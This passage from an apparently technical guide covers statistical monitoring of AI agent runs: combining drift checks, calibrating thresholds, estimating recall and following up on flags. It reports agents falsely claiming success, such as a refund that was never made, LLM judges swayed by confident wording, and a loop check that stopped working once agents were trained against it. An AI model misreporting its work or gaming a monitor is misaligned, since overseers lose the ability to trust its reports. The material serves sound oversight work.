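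Using a second check would catch more of the failures among the 165 customer service runs, 144 of which failed. At a false positive rate of about 10%, the activation and text distance checks both flagged 62 of the failed runs. Activations alone flagged another 18, and text distance alone another 28. Flagging a run if either check fires would catch 108 failures (75%), while requiring both would catch 62 (43%). If the checks had been independent among the failed runs, both would have flagged about 50, so they partly detect the same failures.

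### Adding the scores together

Another option is to combine the checks into one score before setting a threshold. *Structural Baselines* turns each signal into a standard score and adds them:

combined score = sum of (score − trusted mean) / (trusted standard deviation)

with every signal arranged so that higher means more unusual. The threshold is then a quantile of the trusted runs' combined scores, so there is only one test and nothing to correct.

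Suppose a run on the date parser scores 2.0 for length, 1.75 for low similarity and 0.5 for repetition. If scores follow a bell curve, a Bonferroni correction for three checks at 5% overall sets each threshold at 2.13, so no check flags the run. The combined score is 4.25. If the three scores are independent among good runs, their sum has a standard deviation of √3 = 1.73, which puts the run 2.45 standard deviations above the mean. Only 0.7% of good runs would score that high.

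The result changes if all three scores rise with length, as many scores do, because they then largely measure the same thing. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8 among good runs, the standard deviation of the sum is √(3 + 6 × 0.8) = 2.79. The same run is then 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and about 6% of good runs would score as high.

The quantile of the combined trusted scores already accounts for correlation between checks, because correlated scores also spread the trusted sums more widely. Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes the checks are independent. With a ratio of 6.3 each, one flag raises a 5% probability to 25%, and a second independent flag raises it to 68%. If the second check only duplicates the first, the probability stays at 25%. Removing the part of each score that length predicts, as described earlier, reduces the overlap between checks.

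Adding scores can hide a fault that only one check detects. A repetition score of 4 is extreme by itself, but if the run's other two scores are each −1, the sum is an unremarkable 2. The no-op diff check has a yes-or-no result, so it is better kept as a separate flag. Adding the three signals also helped little on the 165 runs, with an AUROC of 0.813 against 0.805 for text distance alone. Using failure labels to choose the weights improved on equal weights by only 0.003.

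### Running one check again and again

Repeating a check after every step creates the same problem within a single run. If a check flags 1% of good steps and the steps are independent, the chance that a good run of 50 steps gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

Neighbouring steps are usually related, so the real figure would often be lower. A Bonferroni correction would still set the threshold at 0.02% per step, which would take 4,999 trusted scores.

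PrefixGuard and E-valuator avoid this by recording the highest score in each trusted run and setting the threshold at a quantile of those maxima. A new run exceeds the threshold at some step only if its maximum does, so the software can check after every step without raising the false positive rate. A 1% threshold again needs only 99 trusted runs. As with near-repeat scores, the trusted runs should be of similar length.

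Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on agents whose steps a second model had scored for the chance of success. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-fact questions, they were willing to flag up to 40% of the good runs. Stopping a run whenever its score fell below 0.4 flagged 60% of the good runs and 84% of the bad ones. A threshold based on each run's most extreme score flagged 12% of the good runs and 36% of the bad ones. Their full method, which also learns from labelled failures how scores change over the course of a bad run, flagged 31% of the good runs and 78% of the bad ones.

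Repeating a test over weeks, such as checking every day whether agents' runs have become longer, also makes a false alarm more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect with a language model that grades outputs, testing whether the gap between its grades and human ones had changed. A standard test at the 5% level, rerun on recent data after every new observation, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

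Li replaces it with a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed. For run length, the bet's value could start at 1 and be multiplied by 1.2 after each run longer than the trusted median and by 0.8 after each shorter one. If half of all runs are still longer than that median, the expected value stays at 1, and the chance that the bet ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks. If 70% of runs are longer, the bet reaches 20 after about 50 runs.

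### Many runs at once

A team with a large batch of runs may prefer to limit the share of false alarms among its flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m runs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, and flags the first k runs. On average, at most a share q of the flags are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values are not independent, because they are all calculated from the same trusted runs. Bates and colleagues proved that this limit still holds despite the dependence.

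However, the procedure needs a large trusted set. With 1,000 runs to test, 200 trusted runs and q = 20%, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, so it flags nothing unless at least 25 of the tested runs are more extreme than every trusted run.

Other methods fail when the p-values are calculated from the same trusted runs. Fisher's test combines all the p-values in a batch to check whether any run is unusual. Bates and colleagues showed that, for large sets with three times as many new runs as trusted ones, a Fisher test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time.

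### Estimating recall from unflagged runs

Reviewing only the flagged runs measures precision but not recall, because the missed runs are all among the unflagged ones. A random sample from the whole batch would include some of them, but *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) shows why this is expensive. The number of runs to review is proportional to

recall × (1 − recall) / (w² × base rate)

where w is the desired precision of the estimate. If w is a standard error of 10 percentage points and recall is about 63%, the sample needs about 23 bad runs. That means reviewing roughly 470 runs when 5% are bad and 2,300 when 1% are.

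*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), written for document searches, samples the retrieved and unretrieved items separately. For agents, the estimate is

recall = bad flagged runs / (bad flagged runs + estimated bad unflagged runs)

In the example of the 1,000 runs with 127 flags, reviewers read all 127 flagged runs and find 32 bad ones. They then read a random 100 of the 873 unflagged runs and find 2 bad ones. That 2% rate suggests that the 873 include about 17 bad runs, which puts recall at about 32/(32 + 17) = 65%.

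Finding 2 bad runs in a sample of 100 unflagged runs is compatible with a true share of 0.2% to 7%, so recall could be anywhere from 34% to 94%. Finding 8 in a sample of 400 narrows the range for recall to between 48% and 81%. Even if a sample of 100 contained no bad runs, up to 3% of the unflagged runs could still be bad, and recall could be as low as 55%.

Dividing the unflagged runs into groups by score and sampling each group separately makes better use of the reviewers' time. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for estimating how many harmful comments a platform misses. Suppose 173 unflagged runs scored just below the threshold and 700 scored well below it. Reviewers find 4 bad runs in a random 60 of the first group and 1 in a random 100 of the second. The estimated number of missed runs is 173 × 4/60 + 700 × 1/100, or about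 18.5. A score that separates good runs from bad ones poorly makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people judge the sampled runs and each group is weighted by its size.

Reviewers should apply the same definition of "bad" to both samples, preferably without knowing which runs the check flagged. If they judge whether each run stayed on its assigned task, they can estimate the check's recall for drift, which they couldn't do from test results alone.

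## Following up a flag, and why it is not proof

Each check measures something that tends to accompany drift, such as length or repetition, not drift itself. The clearest evidence is an experiment in which removing most of one agent's loops barely changed how often it succeeded.

### Removing loops from an agent

Chen and colleagues, whose definition of a loop appeared earlier, also trained models to stop looping. Whenever an agent repeated a call and got the same result, they paired the repeated call with the agent's next action that was neither a loop nor the same call. They then trained the model to prefer the later action using direct preference optimisation, which makes one response more likely relative to another. The training data did not include whether a run had succeeded, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

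| Model | Runs with a loop | Success rate | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

If loops had caused many of Qwen3-8B's failures, training that reduced them should have clearly raised its success rate. For this model, loops look more like a symptom of not knowing how to continue. After training, the agent repeats itself less but still doesn't know what to do next.

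A second test supports this reading. The surrounding software blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. Only 5.7% of runs then executed a loop, but the success rate was 25.3%, almost the same as before. The agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block.

The result for Qwen3-32B is consistent with loops causing some failures. Each run was limited to 30 turns, so each repeated call used a turn the agent could have spent on the task. But training also changed when the agent stopped and which actions it chose, so the gain may have come from those changes instead. The blocking test could help separate these explanations, but it covered only Qwen3-8B.

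A larger drop in looping did not reliably bring a larger gain in success rate. Llama-3.1-8B's share of looping runs fell from 43.7% to 2.0%, and its success rate rose by 1.6 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B still looped in 26.0% of runs after training, but its success rate rose by 5.6 points.

### When a check becomes a training target

Before training, a loop check would have caught about 63% of Qwen3-8B's failed runs, based on the failure rates given earlier for runs with and without loops. After training, the agent fails about as often, in 74.1% of runs, but only 6.1% of runs loop. Even if every looping run failed, the check would catch only about 8% of the failures (6.1/74.1).

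An agent can also lower its loop rate by doing less. With a higher learning rate, training reduced looping runs to 0.7%, but the average run lasted only 1.6 steps and success fell to 19.3%. Chen and colleagues prove a limit for agents that can't tell new actions from repeated ones:

average number of working actions ≤ ε / δ

where ε is the average number of loops allowed per run and δ is the lowest chance that a working action is a loop. Working actions are those after the first summary of the history, apart from looking at the task and submitting an answer. If at least one in five such actions is a loop, an agent that averages 0.1 loops per run can take at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 working actions per run. To do more work without more loops, it has to get better at recognising what it has already done.

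The trained Qwen3-8B seems to have done some of both. When tested at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped, it repeated the call 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%. It was no more likely to choose the action that had ended the loop, but it submitted an answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

However, loops also became rarer at the same stage of a run, falling from 22.3% to 4.1% of steps six to ten. Stopping early did little harm on the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average. Both versions succeeded in 30.1% of runs on these tasks, the trained one in 2.7 steps and the untrained one in 13.0.

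So the training prevented a lot of wasted work, but a low loop rate stopped being evidence of a good run. The same could happen if a team keeps rewriting an agent's instructions until the flags disappear. To find out whether the agent has improved, the team needs a measure it didn't use when rewriting the instructions, such as a separate set of tests.

### What would settle each flag

Every check has innocent explanations for a flag and kinds of bad work that it misses. A more direct test can usually distinguish them:

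| Check | Innocent explanation | Bad work that passes | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | a hard task, or requested tests and documentation | a fix to the wrong bug in the usual number of steps | run the task's tests, then compare each part of the diff with the request |
| Repetition | waiting for a job to finish | irrelevant work with new calls at every step | check the job's real status and whether anything changed between the calls |
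| Similarity to the task | a necessary repair to the build | a parser that still accepts 30 February | undo the side work and see whether the task is still possible; give the parser the date |
| No-op diff | someone had already fixed the bug | a diff that changes the wrong behaviour | run the task's tests on the starting and final files |
| Revert test | a useful block that the tests don't cover | code that rejects only the one date in the tests | try other dates with and without the block |

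### The order of follow-up

The easiest evidence to get is usually in the log, so a reviewer can start there. Suppose a length check flags a 90-step run on the date parser.

1. **Read the flagged part of the log.** The reviewer finds where the extra steps are and what happened just before them. Here, 40 steps followed a build error and another 15 went into rewriting the parser's error messages.
2. **Compare that part with the task text.** The agent needed a working build to test its fix. The instruction didn't mention error messages, so those 15 steps need more explanation.
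3. **Rerun the tests.** The reviewer uses the original test files. A pass shows that the fix works on the tested dates, but not that the user wanted the new messages.
4. **Inspect the final state.** The reviewer gives the parser 30 February, 31 April and 29 February in a leap year, and looks at the messages it returns.
5. **Ask the person who set the task.** If the instruction leaves room for doubt, only that person can say whether the new messages are welcome.

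The fourth step matters most when an agent acts on something other than files. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies runs in which the agent reported success but the task had failed. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of it. Such false successes made up almost half of the failures on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks.

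On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, the share was 3%. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false claims, but only the telecom tasks had such a customer, and they included just 15 false successes.

### What a flag justifies

One flag is enough reason to review a run. It can also justify a pause before a step that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a record, because a short delay usually does little harm if the flag is wrong.

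A single flag does not justify discarding the work. When bad runs are rare, most flagged runs are good, and even a run that looks stuck may recover. When Chen and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's runs as soon as a detector judged them stuck, success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%, and the average run was only about two steps shorter. The drop is about 10 tasks in 300, so part of it may be chance.

A flag also does not support a finding of misconduct. Repeated calls can come from a faulty status tool, a summary that left out an earlier call, or an agent that ignored its instructions, and the count is the same in each case. To show that an agent knowingly broke a rule, a reviewer would need at least evidence that the rule was in the agent's context. Even then, the agent may have tried to follow the rule and made a mistake.

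*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a two-stage response for agents at financial institutions, so that a single score above the threshold never triggers an irreversible action. Its evidence is a simulation of 17 agents. In that simulation, a common way of calibrating the drift check raised first-stage flags on roughly 90% of the normal agents in the strictest risk tier, only because the calibration samples were the wrong size.

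Teams should also record every flag and what they did about it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that people could use a low-compute detector to quietly drop failing runs instead of reporting them. If the flags are in the audit record, someone can notice that runs are missing.

### Using checks to decide when to consult a model

A flag can also trigger help for the agent during the run. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, built LivePlan, which uses fixed rules to determine when to consult a language model. Before each action, LivePlan adds the proposed step to a graph of earlier steps and to a sequence of phases, such as searching, patching and validating, and then checks for ten patterns.

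The software blocks the proposed action in some cases, such as when the agent is about to submit an untested patch or keeps repeating a cycle. After five blocks in a row, it lets the agent proceed. For other patterns, such as more than seven consecutive steps in the same phase, it only adds advice, because a long search may be necessary when a bug affects several parts of the program.

When a rule fires, a second model reads the recent steps and suggests what to do next. If it gave advice less than five steps ago, the agent receives a standard message instead. On Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of software problems, the researchers compared LivePlan with consulting the second model every five steps:

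| Agent's model | Solved without help | Solved with advice every five steps | Solved with LivePlan | Solved tasks lost, every five steps | Solved tasks lost, LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 11 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 17 | 7 |

The last two columns count tasks that the agent had solved without help but failed with it. Both methods solved similar numbers of new tasks, so LivePlan's advantage came mainly from causing fewer of these failures. In one run with regular advice, the agent had just opened the file with the bug when the second model wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep searching. Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked both to diagnose a run and to give advice tends to find a problem.

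Matching one of the rules is poor evidence of failure. Without LivePlan, 86.2% of runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified showed at least one of the patterns. LivePlan consulted the second model in 83% to 94% of the SWE-bench Pro runs, so the rules mostly affected when and how often that model gave advice, not whether it did.

Much of the benefit also came from the advice. With standard messages alone, the gains were 3.2, 5.8 and 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 for the full system. The second model was chosen to be stronger than the agent's own, so these gains don't measure how well the rules detect drift.

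### Language models as second readers

A language model can also check a flagged run before a person does, but its result may add a lot of information or none. As noted earlier, the judge in Sinha's test, GPT-4o-mini, flagged 7% of good answers and caught 67% of wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67/0.07 = 9.6. Suppose a flagged run has a 25% chance of being bad. That chance rises to 76% if a model with these error rates also flags the run and falls to 11% if it doesn't, so a run that passes the second check may still be bad.

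This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that error rates on agent runs match those Sinha measured on question answering. The false positive rate is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 13.7%.

In Naagarajan and Streif's customer service study, a judge based on Mistral-24B labeled 99% of the runs failures, so its labels hardly distinguished good runs from bad ones. Ranking the runs by the judge's estimated probability of failure was no better than guessing (AUROC 0.433, 95% confidence interval 0.358 to 0.501).

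The judges in Advani's study tended to err in the other direction. Regardless of the actual outcome, they scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the closing message contained confident phrases such as "successfully" than when the agent admitted failure. Hiding the closing message gave the best AUROC, 0.640, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise it further.

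Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, a set of tasks in apps for email, shopping and payments, where the best judge scored 0.54. That result is weaker evidence, because the test compared failed runs that claimed success with failed runs that admitted failure. A judge that recognised every run as a failure would also score about 0.5.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better on τ²-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The paper compares this 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and 45% of the judge's. If the judge flagged 10% of its runs, it could have caught at most about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and it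 still favours the classifier.

The classifier needs labelled failures for training, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks. Advani calls it "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor" and recommends checking the final state directly when more is at stake.

Written definitions can make a second reader more useful. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, compared models' verdicts with human labels on 300 runs, looking for faults in how the agent worked:

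| Model | Precision, short instruction | Precision, written guide | Recall, short instruction | Recall, written guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 41% | 84% | 88% |
| Kimi-K3 | 24% | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 19% | 54% | 72% | 100% |

Human readers labelled only 25 of the 300 runs as having a fault, so these percentages are rough. The guide also contained the rules those readers had used, so part of the improvement may come from matching their definitions. That is still useful, because a team wants the model to apply the same definition of drift as its reviewers.

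Even with the guide, about half of the models' flags were wrong. For a smaller model trained for this job in the same paper, about a third of the flags were wrong, judged against another model's labels. The paper warns that using the smaller model to block runs without human review could stop legitimate work. Before relying on any second reader, a team should test it on both good and bad runs of its own, because a reader that flags every run will look accurate if it is tested only on bad ones.

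### When human readers disagree

Reviewing a run by hand isn't always conclusive either. OpenClawBench contains 31,264 runs by agents based on six models, on tasks that test tool use. Of the 31,135 runs that passed their task's test, 2,904 (9.33%) were labeled as having an anomalous process. For example, an agent might ignore an error and continue with riskier actions, or save changes before resolving an important ambiguity. These faults overlap with drift but are not the same as it.

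A language model assigned those labels, and it was probably too strict. A later version of its labels differed from the human labels on 20 of the 300 runs that people had also labelled. In all 20, the model had marked a fault where the final human label was normal. It marked 45 runs in total, so people confirmed 25 of them, or 56%. The 9.33% comes from an earlier round of labelling, so the 56% can't be applied to it directly, but the true share may well be lower.

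The human readers also disagreed with each other. In a separate set of 140 runs, chosen to include more of the rare faults, two people agreed on whether there was a fault in 118 cases (84%). On the 300 runs, they agreed in 278 (93%), but agreement was easier there because most of the runs were plainly normal. They disagreed on 22 runs, almost as many as the 25 that were finally counted as faulty. Cohen's kappa was 0.621.

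Disagreement of this size makes any measured recall or precision uncertain, because a different reader would have counted different runs as bad. The two readers differed on 26 of the 300 runs, including disputes about the type of fault, and written rules for borderline cases resolved 18 of them. For the date parser, a team could decide in advance that an unrequested test for 30 February is part of the task but an unrequested rewrite of the error messages is drift.
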